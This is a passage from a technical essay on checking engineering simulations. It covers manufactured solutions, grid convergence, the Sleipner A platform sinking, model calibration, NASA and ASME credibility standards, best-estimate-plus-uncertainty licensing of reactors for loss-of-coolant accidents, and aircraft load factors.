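For example, a rod of length 1 has both ends held at a temperature of zero. Its temperature T satisfies −k d²T/dx² = q, where k is the conductivity and q is the heat generated at each point. The tester chooses T = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends. Differentiating twice gives q = kπ² sin(πx). The tester enters this heat source and checks whether the code returns sin(πx). The heat source doesn't have to be realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics. Schwer gives a similar example for a beam, choosing a bent shape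 and calculating the load that would produce it.

The code's answer will still contain discretisation error, so the tester looks at how fast the error shrinks. For a method of order p, the error is roughly proportional to hᵖ once the cell size h is small enough. The standard method for this equation is second order, so halving the cells should divide the error by four. With 4, 8 and 16 cells, the errors at the middle of the rod are 0.0530, 0.0130 and 0.0032. The observed order of accuracy is

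p = ln(error before halving / error after halving) / ln 2,

which gives 2.03 and then 2.01, as it should.

If a mistyped constant in the code makes the conductivity 1 per cent too low, the errors become 0.064, 0.023 and 0.013, and they level off at about 0.010 however fine the mesh. A tester who ran only the 16-cell mesh would see an answer within 1.4 per cent of the right one and might well accept it. Comparing the errors across meshes reveals the mistake, because the observed order of convergence falls towards zero as the errors level off.

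The test covers only the parts of the code that the made-up solution uses. For example, if the temperature varies in only one direction, a mistake in the terms for another direction will go unnoticed. Many developers rely mainly on regression tests, in which they rerun old problems after each code change to see whether the results differ. Schwer considers this to provide minimal confidence in today's complex codes.

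### Machine-checked numerical programs

A manufactured solution tests only selected cases, but a proof can cover all of them. In *Trusting Computations*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012) proved the correctness of a short C program that calculates how a wave travels along a string. They used the proof checker Coq, which verifies every logical step, and other tools that proved many of the simpler steps automatically.

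They proved that the program always finishes without a failure such as an overflow, that its method is second order, and that its rounding error stays within a stated bound. The proof assumes that the true solution is smooth and that the wave crosses less than one cell in each time step. Together these results limit the total error to

A(Δx² + Δt²) + B/Δt²,

where Δx is the cell size, Δt is the time step, and A and B are constants that they extracted from the proof. The first term is the method's own error, which shrinks as the mesh gets finer. The second is rounding error, which grows because more steps mean more rounding. For a string of length 1 followed for one unit of time, B is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Rounding therefore adds at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 time steps, but the limit rises to 4 × 10⁻⁶ with 10,000.

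The proof of the program, which is a few tens of lines long, took several person-months and more than 16,000 lines of Coq, some of them generated automatically. Boldo and colleagues could hardly imagine doing the same for the numerical software of a large aircraft. Mathematicians have since moved on to the finite element method, which most structural codes use. *Finite element method. Detailed proofs to be formalized in Coq* (2024) provides the detailed pen-and-paper proofs that this work needs, and *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) formalises a standard family of elements in Rocq, as Coq is now called. These results could contribute to a proof of an industrial code, but such a proof is still a long way off.

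The error bound in such a proof holds for every permitted input, so it can be far larger than the actual error in a particular run. Engineers usually want an estimate of the error in that run, even without a guarantee, and ordinary verification aims to provide one. Boldo and colleagues also took the wave equation as given, so their proof is not evidence about how real strings behave.

### Grid convergence

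For the turbine blade, nobody knows the exact solution of the equations, so the engineer has to estimate the discretisation error from the code's own results. The engineer runs the code on three meshes, halving the cell size each time, and gets peak temperatures of 904, 976 and 994 K. The first halving changed the result by 72 K and the second by 18 K, so the observed order is

p = ln(72/18) / ln 2 = 2.

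If each further halving also changes the result by a quarter as much as the one before, the remaining changes will be 4.5 K, 1.1 K and so on, which add up to 6 K. The extrapolated answer for an infinitely fine mesh is therefore 1000 K, and the three meshes were off by 96, 24 and 6 K.

Extrapolation can go wrong, so engineers usually report an error band around the finest result. The grid convergence index, which Patrick Roache introduced in the 1990s, multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor, normally 1.25 for a study with three meshes:

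GCI = 1.25 × (|994 − 976| / 994) / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.75 per cent.

The uncertainty band extends about 7.5 K either side of 994 K. The factor of 1.25 comes from experience with many problems with known answers, and the band is meant to contain the exact solution of the equations about 95 per cent of the time.

The calculation is only meaningful if the results settle into the expected pattern. If the third mesh had given 960 K, the engineer would have had no basis for extrapolating and would have needed finer meshes. In three dimensions, each halving of the cell size creates eight times as many cells, so finer meshes require much more computation. Some quantities never settle, such as the stress at a perfectly sharp inside corner, which is infinite in the equations. A grid study also cannot reveal a mistake in the equations, because a code can converge smoothly to the wrong answer. Even so, Schwer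 thought the lack of such studies might be the largest omission in the verification of structural calculations, and found it distressing because it was relatively easy to fix.

### Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a ballast test. The 22 people on board escaped, but the base imploded as it sank and nothing could be salvaged. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

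The base of the Sleipner structure was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. The small triangular gaps between them, called tricells, were open to the sea at the top, so water inside them pressed outwards on the cell walls, and one of these walls failed. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reports the findings of an investigation by the oil company Statoil. The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements. In the area that failed, the calculated shear forces, which tend to slide one part of a wall past the next, were only 53 per cent of the correct values, an underestimate of 47 per cent. Other accounts put the underestimate at 43 or 45 per cent.

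An engineer could have calculated the shear force by hand. The water pressed evenly on the wall, so each end had to carry half the load. For a wall spanning 5 metres, the shear force at each end is the pressure times 2.5 metres for each metre of height. *The Sleipner Incident* (NAFEMS, 2016) compares this answer with finite element results. On a coarse mesh of distorted elements like the designers', the calculated shear force was 48 per cent too low at the point where the code evaluated it. It was 62 per cent below the maximum shear force in the wall, which occurs at the ends. The results rose towards the true value as the mesh was refined, so a coarse mesh was unsafe because it underestimated the force. The designers had used one because they were modelling the whole platform with the computers of the time.

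Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, draws on internal investigation reports and interviews with the engineers to dispute that the designers made an error they could have recognised. The elements in the tricells were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees, and the team's handbook reported generally good results up to 45 degrees. After an outside reviewer raised concerns about irregular elements, two consultants examined every instance, and the team corrected some but judged that those in the tricells did not matter. The team had also filled in the sharp corners of the tricells, which everyone considered a smart way to save weight, and this cut the number of elements in the wall from six to four.

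Wackers explains well how competent people came to accept the mesh, but the case shows why engineers need grid studies. They cannot use a general rule about angles to determine the size of the error in their own calculation. Had they refined the mesh of a single tricell, they would have seen the calculated shear force rise, even without knowing the right answer.

Correct shear forces alone would not have saved the platform. Statoil's investigators concluded that the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis, and that its steel reinforcement was badly arranged. The formula for the wall's strength was also wrong. According to Collins and colleagues, the concrete design code implied that the wall would hold until the water pressure reached a head of 120 metres. It failed at about 65 metres, when it should have safely withstood 70. A more realistic model of reinforced concrete,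 based on extensive experiments, predicted failure at 62 metres. The error in the load was a solution verification problem and the error in the strength was a validation problem, and both made the wall look safer than it was.

The same error was in the design of Draugen, another platform then under construction. Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) describes how Shell, Draugen's operator, stopped work for about three months while independent analysts checked the structure. For the new Sleipner base, the engineers decided that finding every flaw in the software would take too long, so they designed the base by hand, using methods from 20 years earlier. They had built most of it by the time the new computer results arrived.

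### Comparing a simulation with an experiment

Suppose the engineer now tests the blade in a rig and measures a peak temperature of 1040 K. The simulation gave 994 K, but the difference is not all the model's fault, because the mesh, the inputs and the measurement all contain errors too. ASME's standard VVUQ 20, which covers fluid flow and heat transfer, provides a way to separate them. The comparison error is

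E = S − D,

where S is the simulation result and D is the experimental data. If the other errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is given by

u_val² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D²,

where the three terms are the numerical, input and data uncertainties. The error in the model itself then probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

The engineer estimates each uncertainty from different evidence. The grid study gave a band of 7.5 K, and if that is a 95 per cent range, the standard uncertainty is about half as much, or 4 K. To estimate the uncertainty from the inputs, the engineer changes each one and reruns the code. If the gas temperature in the rig is uncertain by 20 K and each kelvin moves the peak by 0.8 K, it contributes 16 K. If the alloy's conductivity contributes another 12 K, the two combine to √(16² + 12²) = 20 K. When there are many inputs, or their effects interact, engineers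 usually run the code repeatedly with randomly drawn values instead. The measurement uncertainty, estimated from the temperature sensors' calibration records, might be 15 K.

In this example, E is −46 K and u_val is √(4² + 20² + 15²), or about 25 K, so the model error is roughly between −71 and −21 K. The model seems to underpredict the blade's temperature, which is the dangerous direction. But these are standard uncertainties, so if the errors are normally distributed, the range has only about a two in three chance of containing the model error. Doubling its width to reach about 95 per cent gives −97 to +5 K, which no longer excludes zero error.

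Imprecise measurements can hide a model's errors. If the sensors were uncertain by 100 K, the validation uncertainty u_val would be 102 K, and a difference of 46 K between simulation and experiment would seem unremarkable. Agreement within the uncertainties is therefore weak evidence unless the uncertainties are small compared with the margin the safety case depends on. A simulation may also match a single measured temperature by chance, so ASME has added a supplement, VVUQ 20.1, for comparing many measured quantities at once.

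Old experiments make poor validation tests because their reports often omit inputs that the simulation needs. Schwer cites a report that describes a plate only as A36 steel. This grade has a minimum yield strength of 36,000 pounds per square inch, but the plate may have been much stronger, so the analyst has to guess its strength. He recommends experiments designed for validation, with repeated tests to measure scatter. The experimenters should withhold the results from the modellers until the predictions are in, because people tend to tune a model once they know the results.

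ASME's guide recommends validating a model of a complex system in a hierarchy, from the system's components upwards. For the blade, engineers might start with heat flow in a bar of the alloy, then test a plate with one cooling channel, a single blade in a hot wind tunnel, and finally an instrumented engine. In the early tests they can control the conditions closely and study one process at a time. The engine test includes all the interactions, but it is expensive and has few places for sensors. If engineers tested only the engine, they could not tell a good model from one whose errors happened to cancel.

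### Calibration and model discrepancy

The engineer could also remove the 46 K difference by raising the assumed rate of heat transfer from the gas until the simulation gives 1040 K. This is called calibration. It is often necessary, but the rig measurement can then no longer be used to test the model, because the engineer has adjusted the simulation to match it.

Schwer shows how to calibrate a model while keeping the validation test independent. Suppose a model of an aircraft wing treats the wing's attachment to the fuselage as perfectly rigid, and its predictions don't match the wing test. To allow for some flexibility, the analyst builds a laboratory model of the joint, measures its stiffness and puts that value into the wing model, rather than adjusting the stiffness until the predictions match the test. The wing test remains independent evidence because the analyst didn't use it to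 set the stiffness.

A calibrated model may still have the wrong form, in which case no setting of its constants is right. Kennedy and O'Hagan dealt with this in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001) by adding a term for model discrepancy. In simplified form, their equation is

D(x) = S(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where x describes the test conditions, θ stands for the constants to be calibrated, δ(x) is the discrepancy and ε is measurement error. The discrepancy is an unknown function of the conditions. They assumed only that it varies smoothly, and used the data to estimate θ and δ together.

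*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows the effect of leaving out the model discrepancy term. Its example is an imaginary machine that would turn effort x into 0.65x of work without friction. Friction reduces the real output to 0.65x / (1 + x/20), but the simulator ignores it and predicts θx. Fitting θ to data for efforts between 0.2 and 4 gives about 0.56 instead of the true 0.65, and collecting more data only makes the analyst more certain of the wrong value. At an effort of 6, outside the range of the data, the fitted simulator predicts 3.4, while the true output is 3.0.

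Including the discrepancy term δ gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but did not by itself recover the true value of the parameter θ. A lower θ with a small discrepancy fits the measurements as well as a higher θ with a large one. The data could not separate the two, so the analysts had to add realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy from physics, for example that friction losses vanish when the effort is zero.

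### Between the validation tests and the application

The conditions that matter in service are often outside the range of the validation experiments. Suppose the blade model's temperature prediction was 20 K too low when the gas was at 1,400 K and 46 K too low at 1,600 K, and the engine will run at 1,800 K. If the discrepancy grows linearly, it will be 72 K in the engine. If it grows by the same factor with each 200 K rise, it will be 106 K. Both curves fit the two data points exactly, so no statistical test on those data can distinguish between them.

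An application can fall outside the validated domain even when each condition is within its tested range. For example, engineers may have tested hot gas with strong cooling and cooler gas with weak cooling, but never hot gas with weak cooling, which occurs if a cooling channel blocks.

Schwer listed quantifying confidence beyond the validation experiments among the problems the profession had yet to solve. The best available answer is the composite approach of Oliver and colleagues, in which engineers extrapolate with a reliable theory and keep each fitted formula within its tested range. This approach would not be enough for the blade if radiation, which the model ignores, became important at the higher temperature. The engineers would then need a test that includes radiation.

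### Whether such models can be validated at all

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz rejected the terms "verification" and "validation" in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They were concerned about models used in public decisions, such as those that predict how groundwater might carry material away from a nuclear waste store. They argued that verifying a statement means showing that it is true, and that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system.

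Their first reason is that natural systems are open. A groundwater model needs the permeability of rock that nobody has drilled, so its inputs are always incomplete, and when a prediction fails it may be unclear whether the theory or an input was wrong. Their second reason is that inferring a model is true from a successful prediction is a logical fallacy, since a different model could have predicted the same thing, or two errors could have cancelled. Calibration makes this worse, because a model with enough adjustable constants can match almost any record. They concluded that the main value of such models is to guide further study, and that observations can confirm a model only partially, which is less than "validated" suggests to the public.

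The usual reply is that engineers do not claim their models are true. ASME defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), by the philosopher Wendy Parker, develops this idea and argues that evidence should test the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. The blade model is false because it ignores radiation, but it could still be adequate for predicting peak temperature to within 100 K under certain conditions. The rig test provides direct evidence for or against that claim.

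This meets the objection that validation would require a true model, but a logical problem remains, because the claim that a model is adequate for untested conditions also goes beyond the evidence. The problem is less severe for a turbine blade than for an aquifer. Engineers can repeat the blade test, measure the inputs, vary one condition at a time and take the blade apart afterwards, which helps to rule out rival explanations for a match between prediction and measurement. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that a model is less likely to be flawed when more observations, and more varied ones, confirm it. Their criticism applies most strongly where engineers cannot run such tests, including predictions of how a waste store will behave over thousands of years.

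### Matching the evidence to the decision

If a model only has to be adequate for a purpose, how much evidence it needs depends on that purpose. NASA applied this principle in its *Standard for Models and Simulations*, NASA-STD-7009. It developed the standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when engineers had relied on a model outside the range of its data. NASA issued the first edition in 2008 and the current one, NASA-STD-7009B, in 2024.

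Under the standard, a project first judges how critical a simulation is, based on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision rests on the simulation as opposed to tests or other evidence. The 2008 edition then rates credibility from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the inputs and the qualifications of the people involved. For validation, level 2 requires agreement with experiments on simple unit problems, level 3 with experiments on the problem of interest, and level 4 with the real system in operation. A project may still use a simulation with a low rating, but the analysts must report the rating and the uncertainty in the results to the person making the decision.

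Under ASME's VVUQ 40, written for medical devices, the evidence for a model should likewise be in proportion to how heavily a decision relies on it and to the consequences if the decision is wrong. The worked example in VVUQ 40.1 concerns the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shin bone. The manufacturer makes the tray in several sizes, uses a simulation to identify the one most likely to break in a fatigue test, and then tests that size in a laboratory. If the simulation picks the wrong size, a weaker tray may go untested, so the model needs solid evidence. It would need considerably more if the manufacturer wanted to skip the laboratory test, even though the code and equations would be the same.

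ASME's list, dated March 2026, still links to the 2018 edition of VVUQ 40. The guide that Schwer described has since become a full standard. Its current edition is ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), which ASME reaffirmed in 2025. None of these documents contains a formula for turning verification and validation results into a probability that the model is good enough. VVUQ 40 leaves that assessment to "sound engineering judgment", and a reviewer who disagrees has to challenge the engineers' reasons for it.

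## Licensing a reactor on a best estimate plus uncertainty

Nuclear regulators let a licence depend on a simulation result if the applicant also calculates how wrong the result could be. Engineers developed this approach for the large-break loss-of-coolant accident, in which one of the biggest pipes in a water-cooled reactor breaks completely.

### The accident

A pressurised water reactor keeps its coolant at about 155 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at around 300 °C. If the break is in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return water to the reactor vessel, steam and water pour out of both ends of the broken pipe for about half a minute. This phase is called blowdown. The chain reaction stops almost at once because it needs liquid water to slow the neutrons. But decaying fission products still give off 6 or 7 per cent of full power, more than 200 megawatts in a large reactor.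 The fuel pellets also hold a lot of heat because their centres run at over 1,000 °C, while the cladding around them runs at about 350 °C. Without cooling, that heat spreads outwards and the cladding temperature jumps by hundreds of degrees within seconds.

As the pressure falls, tanks of cold water pressurised with nitrogen empty into the cold legs. The water is meant to run down the gap between the vessel wall and the core, but steam rising through the gap carries some of it out of the break, which engineers call bypass. When the steam flow weakens, the bottom of the vessel refills, while the core above it is nearly dry and heats up again.

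During the last phase, reflood, water rises through the core at a few centimetres a second. The steam it produces must flow through the pipework to reach the break, and it carries droplets that boil in the hot steam generators. The extra steam raises the pressure above the core and slows the rising water, an effect called steam binding. The cladding temperature peaks again, sometimes twice, before the water cools it, usually within a few minutes.

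The cladding is a zirconium alloy that reacts with steam when very hot. The reaction releases heat and hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle, so it may shatter when the water arrives.

A full-scale test would mean building and fuelling a power reactor and then wrecking it. It would also cover only one size and position of break, with fuel of one age, whereas the regulations require calculations for enough different breaks to include the worst. The closest substitute was the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho, a 50-megawatt reactor whose operators staged loss-of-coolant accidents.

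### The limits in US law

Section 50.46 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46) limits the calculated results of these accidents. The text in force in 2026, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, dates from 1974 and was last amended in 2007. It has five criteria:

- The cladding must not get hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).
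- Oxidation must not consume more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction with steam must not produce more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
- Cooling must continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

These limits rest on materials tests, which can go out of date. *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), proposed revising them because researchers had found new ways for cladding to become brittle, but the NRC never made the change. In 2025 the NRC refused a later petition, summarised in the Federal Register, to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 10 per cent for a large break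 and 1 per cent for a small one.

### From prescribed pessimism to realistic calculation

Appendix K of the 1974 rule also required licensees to use pessimistic models in the calculation. For example, they had to set decay heat 20 per cent above the standard value of the time and take no credit for emergency water injected during the bypass period. The government had adopted the rule after long public hearings in which critics, including some of the government's own safety researchers, objected that nobody had validated the codes against realistic tests.

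If each assumption errs on the safe side, the calculated temperature should be higher than the real one, but Appendix K does not show how much higher. In 1977 an analyst in Idaho removed some of the pessimistic assumptions from a calculation, one at a time. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) reports that the peak temperature during reflood fell by about 390 °C in total, while the blowdown peak hardly changed. The size of the margin therefore depended on which part of the accident mattered most.

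Since 1988 the NRC has also allowed a licensee to use a model that describes the reactor realistically, provided the licensee compares the model with experiments, estimates the uncertainty in the results and shows a "high level of probability" that the reactor stays within the limits. In its guidance, the NRC accepts a probability of 95 per cent. Licensees may still use Appendix K instead.

Licensees had a commercial reason to want the change. Boyack and colleagues list higher power, longer fuel cycles and more heavily used fuel among the possible benefits of demonstrating extra margin. A plant that uses its extra margin in these ways may operate closer to the limit than before, although its owner and the regulator will have a better idea of how close it is.

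### Fourteen steps

The NRC needed to show that the uncertainty could be quantified, and it wanted a standard for auditing licensees' submissions. It assembled specialists from national laboratories, a university and industry, who developed the code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU) method. Its 14 steps are divided into three elements. Steps 1 to 6 establish what a code must do to simulate the accident and whether the chosen code can do it, steps 7 to 10 measure the code's accuracy, and steps 11 to 14 calculate the total uncertainty. The specialists tried the method on a cold-leg break in a common Westinghouse design with four coolant loops.

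| Step | Task | First demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specify the accident | Large break in a cold leg |
| 2 | Choose the plant | Westinghouse four-loop reactor |
| 3 | Identify and rank the physical processes | Six key processes |
| 4 | Freeze the code | TRAC-PF1/MOD1, version 14.3 |
| 5 | Collect its documentation | Manuals, plus the source and accuracy of each fitted formula |
| 6 | Compare the code with the requirements | Usable, but with gaps such as dissolved nitrogen |
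| 7 | Choose experiments for assessment | Tests of single processes and of whole systems |
| 8 | Divide the plant into cells | Same approach for the plant and the experiments |
| 9 | Measure the code's accuracy | Ranges for the important parameters |
| 10 | Determine the effect of scale | Error in bypass changed with scale |
| 11 | Find the uncertainty in the plant's initial state | Fuel properties and the distribution of power |
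| 12 | Calculate the effect of each uncertainty | 184 calculated peak temperatures |
| 13 | Combine the uncertainties | Random sampling, plus five separate corrections |
| 14 | State the total | 95 per cent value for the peak temperature |

Nobody could quantify the uncertainty in every process, so in step 3 experts listed the processes in each part of the plant and ranked them by their influence on the peak cladding temperature. The result is a phenomena identification and ranking table, usually known as a PIRT. The six highest-ranked processes were flow through the break, heat stored in the fuel, pump behaviour with a mixture of steam and water, steam binding, bypass, and the effect of nitrogen. If a panel wrongly ranks a process as unimportant, the uncertainty in that process may never enter the total, so a PIRT needs checking against experiments and trial calculations.

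The code stays frozen because a later change, even an improvement, could invalidate the measured accuracy. The plant and experiment models use the same cell layout for a similar reason. A mesh coarse enough to model a whole reactor has its own errors, and a finer mesh in the validation runs would hide them.

### Small rigs and a full-size vessel

Reactor test rigs usually keep the plant's full height, pressure and fluid, and reduce its power and volume by the same factor, so events happen at about the same speed as in the plant. But a pipe with a hundredth of the cross-section has a tenth of the diameter, so each litre of water touches ten times as much wall. The hot metal boils more water than in the reactor, and the narrow passages leave less room for steam and water to separate.

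Such distortions matter for bypass. The group compared the code with tests in models of the gap at 1/15, 2/15 and 1/5 scale, and in the Upper Plenum Test Facility in Germany, which had a full-size vessel but no nuclear fuel. The code predicted that too much emergency water would reach the bottom of the vessel at small scale and too little at full scale. In the full-size gap, steam can rise near the break while water falls on the far side, which is much harder in a narrow gap. An analyst with only the small-scale tests would have concluded that the code was optimistic, although it was pessimistic for the real plant.

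### The first demonstration

For the blowdown peak, the group varied seven parameters, including the fuel's conductivity and the flow rate through the break. They had no evidence that values near the middle of each range were more likely than values near the ends, so they treated all values in a range as equally likely. Because TRAC was too slow to run thousands of times, they fitted a simple formula, called a response surface, to the temperatures it calculated and sampled the formula 50,000 times.

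Five known problems remained outside the sampling, either because the code could not represent them or because including them would have cost too much. For each one, the group made a bounding estimate and added it as a fixed correction, or bias. The results, converted from Fahrenheit and rounded, were as follows:

| Peak | Mean before biases | 95 per cent value before biases | Biases | 95 per cent value with biases |
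|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blowdown | 628 °C | 786 °C | +61 °C | 847 °C |
| First reflood | 526 °C | 759 °C | +47 °C | 806 °C |
| Second reflood | 403 °C | 724 °C | +131 °C | 856 °C |

The final figure was 856 °C (1,572 °F), about 350 °C below the limit. Before the group added the biases, the highest 95 per cent value occurred during blowdown. Afterwards, it occurred at the second reflood peak, where the biases included 89 °C for a single coding mistake in a heat transfer formula and 59 °C for steam binding. If the group had reported only the sampled uncertainty, its answer would have been 70 °C too low by its own estimate.

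Boyack and colleagues note that a better code would remove the largest biases. Licensees must keep looking for errors in the code after approval. If an error or change alters the calculated peak cladding temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C), they must report it to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

The demonstration covered one code, one plant type and one criterion. The group left out oxidation and hydrogen generation because the peak temperature stayed below the level where those reactions begin. The group also relied on expert judgement at several points, which Boyack and colleagues present, with outside review, as part of the method.

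### Fifty-nine runs

A response surface becomes impractical when there are many uncertain inputs, because the analyst needs enough runs to learn how they interact. GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, popularised a simpler method that uses the code itself:

1. The analysts give each uncertain input a range and a probability distribution.
2. They draw a random value for every input at once and run the code.
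3. They repeat this until they have 59 runs.
4. They take the highest of the 59 peak temperatures as the bound.

This is the tolerance bound used for metal coupons, with simulation runs in place of tests and the highest result in place of the lowest. Engineers call it a 95/95 bound because they can be 95 per cent confident that it exceeds at least 95 per cent of possible results. The method needs the same number of runs for five uncertain inputs as for 50, and does not assume that temperature responds smoothly to any of them.

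The highest of 59 runs is itself random, so a second set will give a different bound, and an analyst may be tempted to try again after a bad result. Suppose exactly 5 per cent of possible results exceed the limit. One set of 59 has a 4.8 per cent chance of containing none of them, but an analyst who allows up to three sets has about a 14 per cent chance of getting one that passes. The analyst therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance. Planning from the start to use more runs, such as the third highest of 124, gives a steadier bound. Bounding temperature, oxidation and hydrogen together at the same confidence also takes 124 runs, using the highest value of each.

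A 95/95 bound does not show how hot the worst 5 per cent of cases get. This gap is more tolerable because the 5 per cent applies only if the pipe breaks, which engineers expect to be very rare, and because cladding does not melt until well above the legal limit.

The bound's bigger omission is any error that the inputs do not represent. The bound describes the population of possible code results, so if the code lacks a process that would heat the cladding by 80 °C, all 59 runs will predict too low a temperature, and another 10,000 runs will not reveal the error. The same applies to a programming mistake, a poor mesh or an input range that is too narrow. CSAU used separate biases to account for such defects, but only those that the group had already found.

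### Extrapolating measured accuracy

Researchers at the University of Pisa compared the code's final results with experiments in many rigs and applied the observed errors to the plant, instead of estimating the uncertainty in each input. If a code's peak temperatures are within 60 °C of the measurements in rigs of several sizes, and the error shows no trend with size, the analysts attach an error band of at least 60 °C to the reactor calculation.

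Such a band can include errors from missing physics, a coarse mesh and the analysts' own choices, without anyone having to identify them. But it does not show which error to reduce, and it requires many experiments similar to the accident being analysed.

The Pisa method also assumes that the errors carry over to full size. Boyack and colleagues rejected that assumption, writing that results from reduced-scale facilities "do not, in themselves, transfer directly to the full-size plant". They used those results to check for problems instead. The bypass tests support their caution, because the code's error had the opposite sign at full scale. The Pisa method does require a check for trends with scale, but where no full-size test exists, the check can only cover scales up to that of the largest rig.

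### Different teams, different bands

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency compared the two approaches in a programme called BEMUSE, which ended in 2011. Teams from several countries analysed a large-break test at LOFT, then a large break at Zion, a shut-down four-loop power station in Illinois, for which there were no measurements. Nearly all the teams sampled the inputs and used the same formula for the number of runs, but the Pisa team extrapolated measured accuracy instead.

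Most teams' bands contained the peak temperature measured at LOFT. This was a fairly easy test, because the result had been public for years. The bands differed considerably in width and position for both LOFT and Zion, and for Zion no experiment could show which team's band was right.

Little of this disagreement came from the statistics, since most teams used the same formula. The teams varied different inputs, from about a dozen to more than 60 for the LOFT test, and often set the ranges by judgement. Their central calculations also differed, even between teams using the same code, which engineers call the user effect. Two competent analysts may divide the vessel into cells differently, choose different options for the flow at the break, or model the same pump differently. A narrow band may therefore mean that a team knows the plant well or that it left something out, and a regulator has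 to examine the inputs to tell which.

The organisers saw the choice of input ranges as the main weakness, and a follow-up programme, PREMIUM, tested whether experiments could improve them. Teams derived ranges for their reflood models from tests at one facility, then used them to predict tests at another. Many of the predicted bands did not cover the new measurements, so ranges fitted to one facility may be too narrow even for another test facility. A later project, SAPIUM, set out a systematic procedure for choosing the experiments, deriving the ranges and checking them against separate data. The usual remedies for user effects are stricter guidelines for building the model, training, and independent review.

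### Extending an approved code

In the US, a licensee often needs the NRC's approval before using a new method of analysis. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would let licensees change some methods without a new review if the NRC had already approved their programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The NRC argues that designers of new reactors could then update their models as operating data come in. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of the year.

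BEMUSE is a reason for caution, because teams following the same procedure reached different answers. An approved programme would need to control the choices that caused those differences. But case-by-case review depends on experienced reviewers, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes an NRC commissioner as saying the agency has been losing its most senior people.

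A 2026 review shows what such reviewers can catch. Studsvik Scandpower makes a code system that calculates the chain reaction in a reactor core. The NRC had approved it for fuel containing up to 5 per cent uranium-235. The company asked to extend the approval to 10 per cent, to fuel that stays in the reactor longer, and to small modular reactors. It had not changed the code and argued that the existing uncertainty factors still applied.

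For the higher enrichments, Studsvik compared the code with five sets of experiments, four of them from the 1960s. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for Studsvik Topical Report*, the errors were larger and more scattered than in the earlier validation. Studsvik attributed this to the unusual geometry of the experiments. This explanation had some support, since a more detailed treatment of neutron scattering improved the agreement, and a more exact code also failed to match some of the measurements. Calculations by Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested that the experiments were less precise than reported.

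Studsvik's code agreed well with the more exact one up to 10 per cent enrichment. The NRC accepted this as useful evidence but noted that both codes could be wrong in the same way, so its staff compared the errors statistically. Below 8 per cent enrichment, the average error was similar to that in the earlier data, although a test on so few experiments can easily miss a real difference. Above 8 per cent, they found a statistically significant bias.

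The NRC acknowledged that poor experiments might be the cause, but without more data it could not rule out an error that grew with enrichment. Studsvik could have tried to justify larger uncertainty factors for the upper range, but it asked the NRC to limit the review to 8 per cent instead. Anyone who wants to use the code between 8 and 10 per cent must now justify it for the particular plant.

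## Certifying aircraft and building structures by analysis and test

Unlike a reactor designer, an aircraft manufacturer can test the complete structure to destruction by building an extra airframe and bending its wings until they break. The test covers only a few of the thousands of combinations of speed, weight, fuel and gusts that the aircraft may encounter, so most of the evidence for an airliner's strength still comes from calculation.

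### Limit load and ultimate load

The US rules for airliners in the eCFR define two levels of load. Limit load is the highest load that engineers expect in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, normally 1.5. For example, a large airliner must withstand a pull-up at 2.5 g. If it weighs 200 tonnes, its wings lift about 200 tonnes in level flight, 500 tonnes in the pull-up and 750 tonnes at ultimate load.

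Under section 25.305 of the rules, the structure may bend at limit load, but not enough to interfere with safe operation, and it must not suffer harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it may deform permanently, but it must carry the load for at least three seconds without failing.

US regulators adopted the safety factor of 1.5 in the 1930s based on experience rather than a calculated probability of failure. The factor has to cover unexpectedly high loads, weak material and errors in the stress calculations, and the rule does not specify how much of it is for each.

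In 2024 the FAA tied the required safety factor to probability in one situation. Some aircraft have systems that reduce the load on the wings, for instance by moving the ailerons in a gust. If such a system fails and the aircraft flies on, the factor depends on the probability of being in the failed state, which is the hourly chance of the failure multiplied by the average time spent in that state. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 hours and lasts five hours, the probability is 0.00005. The factor falls as the failed state becomes rarer, but any failure more frequent than once in 1,000 hours requires the full 1.5.

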